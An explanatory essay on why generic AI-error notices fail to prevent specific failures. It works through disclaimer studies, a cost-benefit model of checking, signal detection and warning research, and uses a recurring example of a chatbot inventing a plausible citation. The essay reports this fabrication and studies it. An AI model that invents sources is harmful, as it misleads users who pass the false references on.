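# Why general warnings about AI unreliability fail to prevent specific failures

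## What a general warning says and what checking requires

Chatbots and AI search products produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong, and most of the companies behind them attach a one-line notice saying so. Such a notice is a *general warning*, which states that the system can err but not where, how or how often. People who have read the notice still pass on AI errors, among them lawyers who have cited nonexistent cases in court. Researchers have therefore asked whether a more detailed warning would change how people check answers, and which details matter.

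Suppose a parent is writing to a school board in favor of a later start to the school day. The parent has seen the line "AI can make mistakes" many times and believes it. They ask a chatbot for the research on teenagers' sleep, with sources, and it produces a one-page summary and ten references. Nine are real, but the seventh is to a paper that doesn't exist, with plausible authors, a real journal and a title much like the others. The parent sends the letter with all ten, even though their general belief about AI was correct.

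### The notices in late 2026

The notices are short and much alike. ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information", as quoted by a user in *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a post on OpenAI's forum. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* reproduces the permanent footnote in Gemini conversations, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". Google's help page on AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, is titled *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. It includes "AI responses may include mistakes" and, further down, the blunter "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes". The wording has barely changed in two years. *AI Disclaimers*, a blog post by mvark (2024), lists the small print of several assistants. ChatGPT's then ended "Check important info", and Anthropic's notice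 for Claude was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses."

The position of the warning varies more. Gregory's Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that Google shows no disclaimer when it first presents medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, readers have to press "Show more" and go to the end of the expanded text to find the notice, which is in smaller, lighter type. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher whom Gregory interviewed, wants disclaimers up front because they "disrupt this automatic trust". Experiments can test whether disclaimers have that effect.

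The companies also publish warnings more specific than the general one. OpenAI's help-center page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists "fabricated quotes, studies, citations or references to non-existent sources" among known errors and advises users to verify any reference to an external document. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* similarly cautions that quotes may look authoritative but have no basis in fact. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that invention is more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information. The warning that the parent needed therefore exists, but it is on pages that people have to look for, and someone who has never thought of invented references has little reason to look.

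In 2023, ChatGPT's window displayed a slightly more detailed notice than it does now: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The programmer Willison (2023) called it clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. OpenAI later dropped "about people, places, or facts", but users probably lost little, because the phrase covers nearly everything one could ask about.

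Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, presents Gemini's notice as an example of the guideline in its title. The notice seems a poor example, since it doesn't describe how well Gemini does anything. Microsoft adds that measures against over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, can backfire, and it urges designers to test them on actual users. Its own terms of use for Copilot described the product as "for entertainment purposes only". In April 2026 a spokesperson called this "legacy language" and promised a revision, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026). Microsoft sells Copilot to companies for office work, so probably few customers took the phrase literally.

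### Disclaimers inside medical answers

A warning can also appear in the answer itself, and several teams have counted how often this happens in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. It counted a disclaimer only when the answer explicitly said the model was unqualified, as in "I am not qualified to give medical advice". On the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in the 2022 generation to 12.4%, then 7.5%, then 0.97% in the 2025 generation. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. On images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64).

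The starting point of that decline is weakly supported because all the 2022 data come from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers but 0.3% of its medication-safety answers, so its average depends heavily on the mix of questions. For images, Sharma and colleagues give a 2025 average of 1.05%, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Their rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash range from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image, and a plain average over their four 2025 models would be about 10%.

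In a later count, the earlier decline in disclaimers continued in OpenAI's models but not in xAI's. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) put 19 mental-health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers, 11% of which included a not-a-doctor disclaimer. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model family or generation. When the question came from a caregiver, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 24% of its answers and the GPT-5 models in almost none. xAI's Grok 3 had no disclaimers in the 2025 count, but its successor, Grok 4.5, included them in half or more of its answers to patients and caregivers.

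Reported disclaimer rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which Flathers and colleagues found in 85% of answers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and found that 97% of 908 answers advised consulting a professional. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers, while Reis and colleagues found explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of them. Different definitions do not explain every gap, though. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a definition close to Sharma's and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays.

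Results also depend on whether researchers use a programming interface or a chat app such as ChatGPT. Sharma, Flathers and Reis all used programming interfaces. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patient questions to the same model versions by both routes. With GPT-5.4, 42% of answers through the programming interface contained self-limiting sentences (those with "I can't" or "I cannot"), compared with 24.7% in ChatGPT, which is what patients would use.

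A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is a general warning limited to one subject. A referral such as "See a doctor about this" tells the reader what check is needed and who can do it, though not which sentence is wrong.

### Six levels of detail

Some warnings locate the error more narrowly than others. The table gives a warning about the parent's summary at each of six levels of specificity. The error rate in it is made up for the example. A *failure mode* is a recognizable way a system goes wrong.

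| Level of detail | A warning for the parent's summary |
|---|---|
| The system | AI can make mistakes. |
| A subject | Answers about scientific research may contain errors. |
| A failure mode | This assistant sometimes invents references that look real. |
| A condition with an error rate | When this assistant lists sources without searching the web, about one in ten does not exist. |
| One answer | This answer probably contains a reference that does not exist. |
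| One passage | No library catalog has a record of reference 7. |

The system-level notice leaves the parent to suspect a page of prose, ten references and every supposed link between them. The failure-mode warning narrows this to the ten references and implies an obvious method, looking them up. The passage-level warning narrows it to one line.

Narrower warnings cover fewer errors. A warning about invented references doesn't help when the summary misdescribes a real paper, which is another error on OpenAI's list in the family guide. Narrower warnings also require the company to know more. Anyone can write the system-level warning, but to give an error rate, the company has to test the system on that type of request. The result is what researchers call a *behavior description*, a statement of how an AI system performs on a defined type of case. To flag reference 7, the company needs software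 that looks up each reference as the answer appears, and a company with such software might do better to delete the reference.

Specific warnings tend to differ from general ones in other ways too. Many include an instruction, and many appear at the moment of use, beside the reference list instead of at the foot of the window. They are often easier to notice because they are longer, less familiar or more colorful. Suppose a company replaced its gray footnote with a yellow box next to the parent's references, with the text, "Some of these may not exist. Search for each title before you cite it." If more people then looked up the references, the cause could be the words "may not exist", the instruction, the position or the color.

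Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) describes a notice that Google was testing under AI Overviews. It was much larger than the old one and included a suggestion to check information in multiple places, but it gave no further detail about likely errors. If that notice made people check more, the increase would be due to its size and instruction. To test the effect of detail, an experimenter has to keep the instruction, timing and appearance the same and vary only the words that locate the error.

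### From doubt to decision

Even a specific and well-placed warning is only a start. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, separates three things that researchers often treat as one. *Skepticism* is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against another source. *Reliance* is letting it affect one's decision. The review also divides verification into the attempt and the success, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. This makes four steps, and the parent can fail at any of them.

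A parent who accepts the notice may still not be skeptical of the answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to doubt. A reader may notice something in the answer that seems implausible, inconsistent or contrary to what they know. That is unlikely here because reference 7 looks like the other references. Or the reader may know that citations in general are error-prone, but the parent can't learn this from "AI can make mistakes."

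Even if the parent comes to doubt the references, they may not check them, because the letter is due tonight and ten searches take time. Or they may pick three references at random, find all three and stop. That is reasonable, but a random three of the ten had a 30% chance of including the seventh.

A check can also give the wrong result. The parent searches for the seventh title, finds a real article on nearly the same topic by one of the named authors, and mistakes it for the cited source. Asking the chatbot whether the reference is genuine would not verify it, because the chatbot is not another source.

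Even a successful check may leave the decision unchanged. The parent finds that reference 7 does not exist and deletes it from the list, but keeps the sentence that cited it. The school board then reads the same unsupported claim without a citation.

People do not always go through the links in order. A parent who distrusts AI may throw out the whole list without looking anything up, which keeps the invented source from reaching the board but also discards nine good ones. This rejection of right answers is called under-reliance, and it would look like success in a study that counted only accepted errors. For that reason, some researchers measure *discrimination*, how well a user tells wrong answers from right ones, separately from the user's overall suspicion.

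Most of the evidence, however, concerns reliance, the last link in the chain. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of their subject, AI advisors that organizations offer to customers, patients or employees, so they drew mainly on related settings such as product search, quizzes and medical questions. Their table classifies 18 studies by the links that each examines. All 18 are marked for reliance, six for verification and two for skepticism; ten are marked for reliance alone, and none for all three. Even these marks may overstate what was measured, because researchers often designed a cue to raise skepticism or prompt verification and then recorded only whether people accepted the answer. If a thousand people did the parent's task and researchers recorded only whether reference 7 ended up in the letter, a warning that nobody noticed could produce the same figure as one that led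 everybody to check in the wrong place.

Blanchard and colleagues judge general warnings to be among the easiest measures for an organization to deploy, but with the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. They find descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising, though on limited evidence, and they think source citations help because they make checking easier. The review is narrative and pools no effect sizes, so "weakest" is a judgment across a handful of dissimilar experiments. None of the 18 studies varied the type of content within one design, for example by comparing a citation with a lower-risk detail. They therefore could not show whether people check an answer harder because they recognize its content as error-prone, which is the step where the parent went wrong.

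## When checking an answer is worth the effort: a worked model

Checking takes time, and few people would check everything a chatbot writes. A user gains on average by checking an answer when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss the user avoids by catching it, and c is the effort the check takes. The rule assumes that a check never leads the user to reject a correct answer. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is relevant only to p, and it applies equally to every answer.

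### A hundred answers, five of them wrong

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions at work and gets five wrong answers. Each missed error wastes an hour later. A check takes five minutes and catches four errors in five. If the user knows the overall error rate but not which answers are riskier, checking any one of them saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes. That is less than the five minutes the check takes, so the user checks nothing and loses 300 minutes to the five errors.

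A sterner warning would not help. If it doubled the user's estimate of p to 10%, the expected gain from checking an answer would be 4.8 minutes, still less than the 5 minutes the check takes. If it raised the estimate above about 10.4%, checking would seem worthwhile for all 100 answers, and the user would spend 500 minutes to save 240. With these numbers, a general warning either changes nothing or makes the user worse off, however the company words it.

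Now suppose that ten of the 100 answers contain citations, that four of those ten are wrong, and that the user knows this. The expected gain from checking one of these ten answers is 0.4 × 0.8 × 60, or 19.2 minutes. Checking all ten takes 50 minutes and saves 192 on average.

| What the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
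| All 100 answers | 500 | 60 | 560 |
| Ten answers at random | 50 | 276 | 326 |
| The ten answers with citations | 50 | 108 | 158 |

The chatbot's overall error rate is 5% in every row. The user who does best has a better idea than the others of where the chatbot's errors are, but no lower opinion of it.

The saving depends on how tightly the errors cluster. In the example, a tenth of the answers contain four-fifths of the errors. If only one of the ten answers with citations were wrong, each check would save an expected 4.8 minutes, too little to justify checking. A warning such as "this assistant sometimes invents references" is true in both cases, so a user also needs a rough error rate to apply the rule.

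In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) reaches a similar result about whether to use AI at all. The model assumes that users see a system's average quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them. Gans compares the system to a bridge that alternates between safe spans of two meters and sagging spans of eight. The average span is five meters, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 meters. Someone who tolerates at most six meters should stay off the bridge unless they can see the pylons, which would let them cross the short spans and avoid the rest. Knowing where a system fails can therefore be valuable even when using it blindly is not worthwhile. A published average can likewise understate the error rate that users meet if their tasks fall in the gaps more often than the test questions did.

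Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give a more general form of the checking rule in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They treat checking as a matter of degree, with diminishing returns to effort, and subtract the work of redoing the task from the benefit of finding an error. They show that small differences in skill can produce large differences in behavior, which also happens in the example above. If two users both put p at 10%, a check is expected to save 4.8 minutes for the one who catches 80% of errors and 5.1 minutes for the one who catches 85%. Only the second saving exceeds the time a check takes, so the slightly better checker checks everything and the other checks nothing.

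Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's payoff from the employer's. A worker who loses an hour to an error may be right, given their own payoff, to skip a check that the employer would want, because the employer or a client loses much more. Even a perfectly specific warning doesn't remove that conflict. In a numerical example, they have workers misjudge an AI system that succeeds on 65% of tasks. Workers who believe the figure is 70% hand over more work than they should, while those who believe it is 60% do more by hand, which prevents some harmful uses of the AI and some helpful ones. A general warning that lowers a user's opinion of a system on all tasks would probably have the same mixed result.

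### When a general warning is enough

The rule favors a general warning in some circumstances, such as when the stakes are high. With the other numbers unchanged, checking every answer is worthwhile once an uncaught error would lose the user more than 125 minutes. At 300 minutes per error, a user who checks all 100 answers spends 500 minutes and saves 1,200. Even then it would be better to know about the citations, because checking only those ten takes 50 minutes and saves 960. The other 90 answers contain one error between them, so checking them is worthwhile only if that error would lose the user more than about nine hours. An error in a drug dose or a court filing could easily do that much harm, so "check everything" is good advice in those cases.

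Making checks quicker has a similar effect. If 5% of answers are wrong and each error loses an hour, a check that takes less than 2.4 minutes is worth making on any answer. If it takes less than about half a minute, it is worth making even on the 90 low-risk answers. A company may therefore encourage more checking by putting a working link beside each claim than by rewriting its notice, but the link has to lead to something that settles the question. An explanation from the chatbot is no substitute because, as Blanchard and colleagues warn, it can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

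A general warning also helps someone who thought errors impossible. For that person p is zero, so no check seems worth the effort, however high the stakes or quick the check. At 300 minutes per error, learning the true rate of 5% would save them 700 minutes over the 100 answers. Few regular users can still believe errors are impossible after years of notices, and the parent with the invented reference did not. Reassurance can revive that belief, however. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when to interrupt an AI agent in a multi-step task, cautions that optimistic accuracy figures may lead users to check less or stop checking.

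### What a specific warning leaves out

A specific warning can make users check less for errors it doesn't mention. Suppose each uncaught error wastes 150 minutes of the user's time, and the user checks all 100 answers because they believe 5% are wrong. The company then announces that answers with citations are the risky ones. The user reasonably concludes that the others are fairly safe and stops checking them.

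This is an improvement if the company is right. But suppose its testers never looked at calculations, ten of the answers contain calculations, and four of those are wrong too. The 100 answers now contain nine errors, with four in citations, four in calculations and one elsewhere. The user who still checks everything spends 500 minutes and saves 1,080, a net gain of 580. The user who checks only citations spends 50 and saves 480, a net gain of 430. The vaguer warning leads to a net gain 150 minutes larger because the specific one is incomplete and the user took its silence about calculations to mean that they were safe. A warning that named both problems would have saved a net 860 minutes.

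The danger is greatest for people who were already checking widely, because someone who checked nothing has no checks to drop. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users relax in this way. Those by Cabrera and colleagues, described in a later section, provide evidence about cases without a warning.

### Suspicion and discrimination

So far the user has judged answers only by type. People also have hunches about individual answers, and they reject some without checking them. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate discrimination from overall suspicion in such judgments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of how well job candidates catch errors in AI-assisted work.

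The theory starts with two rates. H is the share of wrong answers that a user rejects, and F is the share of right answers that the user rejects. Imagine that every answer produces some level of suspicion in the reader, that wrong answers produce more of it on average, and that the levels for each kind follow a bell curve of the same width. The reader rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination. Its name is d-prime, and

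d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, so a reader who rejects half the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones has a d-prime of 0.84. The table compares this reader with two others, and applies their rates to 100 answers of which five are wrong.

| Reader | H | F | d-prime | Wrong answers rejected, of 5 | Right answers rejected, of 95 |
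|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 19 |
| More suspicious | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.84 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Better at telling them apart | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.88 | 4 | 14 |

The more suspicious reader has the same d-prime as before but a lower threshold for rejecting any answer, and so throws out about 12 more right answers to catch less than one more wrong one. The reader in the last row catches more errors and keeps more right answers. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They therefore put true but surprising statements next to the false ones and penalize candidates who change the true ones.

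The d in the checking rule is the chance that one check catches one error, whereas d-prime describes a whole pattern of acceptances and rejections, however it was produced. D-prime can therefore be high even when nobody checks anything. A reader who knows about the citations and rejects all ten of those answers unread throws out four of the five wrong answers and six of the 95 right ones. That gives a d-prime of about 2.4, the best so far, but a few minutes' checking would have saved the six right answers.

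Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are equally bad, a reader should reject an answer only when the ratio of how likely its suspicious features are in a wrong answer to how likely they are in a right one exceeds the odds that the answer is right. Across all 100 answers, those odds are 95 to 5, so the features must be more than 19 times as likely in a wrong answer. Among the ten answers with citations, the odds are 6 to 4, so the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. Among the other 90, it has to exceed 89. A feature twice as common in wrong answers, such as an oddly vague title, would therefore justify rejecting an answer with citations but not one without. A general warning can move only the one threshold that the reader applies to every answer.

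Researchers have begun to report the two quantities separately. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that training raised d-prime, the measure of discrimination, by 0.36, with only a small and statistically insignificant shift in the analysts' readiness to call an image AI-generated. Measuring both mattered because the training used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught people to answer "AI" more often. The task was spotting generated images, so the result is weak evidence about chatbot answers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, use signal detection to distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance after an instruction to be skeptical.

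### "Wolf or puppy" warnings

Product regulation has long produced warnings that do not separate large risks from small ones. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, imagine a village that sounds the same alarm for a wolf as for a puppy. Puppies can bite, so the alarm is never false, but they are far more common than wolves, and people soon learn to ignore it. This fits AI notices better than the fable of the boy who cried wolf, who raised false alarms. "AI can make mistakes" is true whether it appears under the capital of France or under ten references for a letter to a school board.

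Their main example is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings on products containing substances that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. By 2018 the list had more than 800 chemicals. A cancer warning can apply to a lifetime risk as low as one in 100,000, and the risk from smoking is more than 10,000 times that. In an earlier survey by Viscusi, 69% of consumers shown the warning's wording on a product such as breakfast cereal thought it indicated the same risk as the 1966 cigarette warning.

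The same wording may thus lead people who heed it to greatly overestimate a small risk, and people who see it everywhere to start ignoring it. The survey supports the first effect. For the second, Robinson and colleagues offer mostly argument, calling it "reasonable to speculate" that each new warning draws attention from the earlier ones.

Their accounting for a warning resembles the table of readers above. They count a benefit only when people who should stop using a product do so. They weigh that against the loss to people who give up a product that was good for them, and the annoyance or anxiety of everyone who keeps using it. By this standard, a notice that makes a user discard nine real references along with an invented one may do net harm.

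A specific warning can fail by the same standard. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration advised women of childbearing age to avoid shark, swordfish, king mackerel and tilefish, which are high in mercury, while telling them that seafood was an important part of their diet. According to Shimshack and Ward's study of purchases, cited by Robinson and colleagues, the households at risk cut back on all seafood. They took in less mercury but also less beneficial omega-3 fat, for an estimated net loss of about $30 per household. Had they switched to safer fish, they would have gained an estimated $587. These households became more suspicious of fish but no better at choosing it, even though the advice included a list. In 2017 a chart showing which fish to eat and how often replaced that advice. An AI company that warns about invented references might likewise put some users off references altogether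 unless it also tells them which ones are safe to use.

### Whether people weigh costs and benefits

This model assumes that users respond, at least roughly, to the effort and benefits of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of this with an AI system. In five studies, 731 participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers varied how hard its suggestions were to check and how much a right answer paid, and measured how often people accepted the wrong ones.

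Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could check it by following the route by eye. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took real effort to solve unaided. It made no difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve those themselves. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough, which is plausible but was not part of the prediction.

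Making the check harder removed the benefit. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. In a study of 114 people, over-reliance was lower when people earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, participants gave up more pay to get explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

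These results fit the rule's predictions for L and c but don't test p, the quantity a warning is supposed to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy fixed and told participants nothing about it, so that differences in trust would not affect the results. They recorded which exit participants chose but not whether they traced the route first. The mazes were low-stakes, some participants enjoyed them, and every explanation faithfully exposed the error, which a chatbot's explanation often does not.

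Evidence on p comes from outside AI. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1986), in *Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks*, surveyed almost 400 consumers about hazard warnings on products. People's precautions were consistent with the level of risk in the warning, the particular risk and precaution it named, and the economic benefit of being careful. This is encouraging for specific warnings, although people are more likely to notice a label in a survey than a footnote under a chat window.

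Incentives may also solve only part of the problem. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them less willing to rely on AI advice and more often correct, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI advice. Seeing an answer seems to reduce that willingness even when people have a stake in being right.

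Participants in the maze studies also started with knowledge that ordinary users have to get for themselves. The parent, for example, had only a familiar footnote to go on. The participants all practiced with the AI before the main task and learned at once whether each answer was right, so they had just seen it fail on about one maze in five. Those with highlighted routes also knew that a failure looked like a line through a wall.

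## Why knowing that errors happen does not bring particular errors to mind

Unlike the maze participants, someone who has only read "AI can make mistakes" has to think of the possible failures without help. Research in psychology and economics suggests four reasons why people seldom do. They neglect causes that nobody names, nothing prompts them to act on their intentions, they are too reassured by a run of good results, and they judge a chatbot's abilities as they would a person's. Most of the evidence comes from studies of cars, medicine and gambles, so the predictions below about AI warnings are inferences unless an AI study is cited.

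### Causes that nobody names

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other participants did the same with a tree that was missing three of the six main branches. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put those failures under "all other problems", but few people put enough of them there, according to the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

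| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Shortened tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% (46.8% with full adjustment) |

Another 26 people saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They put 22.7% of starting failures under "all other problems", when fully accounting for the missing branches would have meant putting 61.1% there. They attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

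In a study by Slovic and colleagues, professional mechanics adjusted for the omissions more than lay people did, although the researchers describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics put 21.5% under "all other problems" when full adjustment would have been 44.1%. They made about two-fifths of the adjustment needed, compared with about a sixth for lay people who saw the same tree. The difference is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

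The warning "AI can make mistakes" is like a fault tree whose only branch is "all other problems." If people judge chatbot failures the way they judge car failures, they will give that branch too little weight. A notice that lists only some failures is like the shortened tree. The earlier example of a company that warned about citation errors but overlooked calculation errors assumed that users would trust the calculations because the notice didn't mention them. The car study gives us reason to expect that they would.

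Tversky and Koehler explained results of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

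Unpacking a description, or breaking it into named parts, usually adds support. It may remind people of cases they had forgotten or make remembered ones more salient. Suppose the parent gives "this answer is right" a support of 9 and "this answer is wrong" a support of 1. The judged chance of an error is then 10%. If "this answer is wrong" is replaced with "a reference is invented, a finding is misreported, a figure is out of date or something else is wrong", and this has a support of 3, the judged chance rises to 25%, although nothing about the answer has changed.

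Doctors show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw a list that named three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. They put gastroenteritis at 16% on average, compared with 31% for the doctors with the shorter list.

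Another of their experiments is closer to an AI warning because it measured a decision to check. They described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and added that many diagnoses were possible. For half the students, that sentence named only sinusitis; for the rest, it named sinusitis and four other conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second. The longer list also included more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain, whereas sinusitis does not normally call for a scan. The result therefore supports naming failures that a check could find, but is weaker evidence that a longer list helps in itself.

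Naming examples can also backfire. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples did not change judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". They may have thought of the listed diseases instead of the more common ones that would otherwise have come to mind.

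The mix of examples also affects how likely people judge an event to be. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One item asked how likely an Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Across the items, people gave higher estimates when the examples were varied than when they were similar. In a pilot with 86 people, estimates for descriptions with no examples fell between the two.

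This suggests that an AI notice listing "invented references, invented quotations and invented page numbers" could leave the parent less alert to a misreported finding than a notice with no list. A better list would name common failures that differ from one another. Describing the same failure in more detail might add little, since Fischhoff and colleagues found that extra detail in the tree had only small effects. But splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, so a company could also exaggerate a failure by listing it as several.

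### Intentions that nothing sets off

A parent who knows that chatbots invent references may still not look for invented ones. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I want to get my facts right", from an *implementation intention*, which ties an action to a situation, as in "If I see a reference in a chatbot's answer, then I will search for its title before I use it." This kind of plan is supposed to make the situation easier to notice and the action easier to start.

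A plan can have the right form and still be too vague. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives the example "If I have time, then I will study", which leaves the hardest decision unmade. ChatGPT's "Check important information" has the same weakness. The parent, while busy with the letter, has to decide whether the seventh item in a list of references is important information.

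There is a lot of evidence that such plans work, but estimates of the effect have shrunk. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist reports that the effect on behavior was 0.27, which puts the average person with a plan ahead of about 61% of people without one. The overall average was 0.36, and one correction for bias reduced it to 0.15. A newer review, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, covered 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found a small-to-medium effect.

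The effects were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal. Two field studies described in The Behavioral Scientist fit the last condition. At an English medical practice, 92% of women who had planned when, where and how to make an appointment attended cervical screening, compared with 69% of the others. The 114 women had all returned a questionnaire and were already highly motivated. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 primary, by contrast, callers tried to get registered Democrats to plan their trip to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to a call and 42.9% among those who were not, although the callers never reached many of those assigned.

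This suggests that an AI notice should connect something visible on the screen to a specific action. Such a notice would help a parent who would hate to send a false reference but has never decided when to check for one. It would do little for a parent who thinks ten searches are too much trouble. Reading a company's plan may also be less effective than making one's own, as the women at the medical practice did.

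Some errors have no visible cue. A reference is easy to spot, but a misreported finding looks like any other sentence. Only someone who had already checked could follow the rule "If a finding is misreported, check it." The user would need a broader cue, such as any sentence that the letter's argument depends on.

### A run of good answers

Warnings often reach people who have already used a product many times without harm. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) studied this with repeated choices in which one option carried a small chance of a large loss. People warned after a period of safe experience responded less to the warning than people warned at the start. Both groups had the same information by then, so the difference came from the order in which they got it.

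Experience makes rare errors seem rarer partly because a small sample of answers often contains none. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a person who reads ten of them has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. About 32% of such readers will see one error, which suggests a rate of 10%, and the rest will see more. The average rate across all these readers is correct, but most of them have never seen the chatbot fail. As chatbots improve, error-free runs get longer. At an error rate of 1%, a reader has the same 60% chance of getting through 50 answers without seeing an error.

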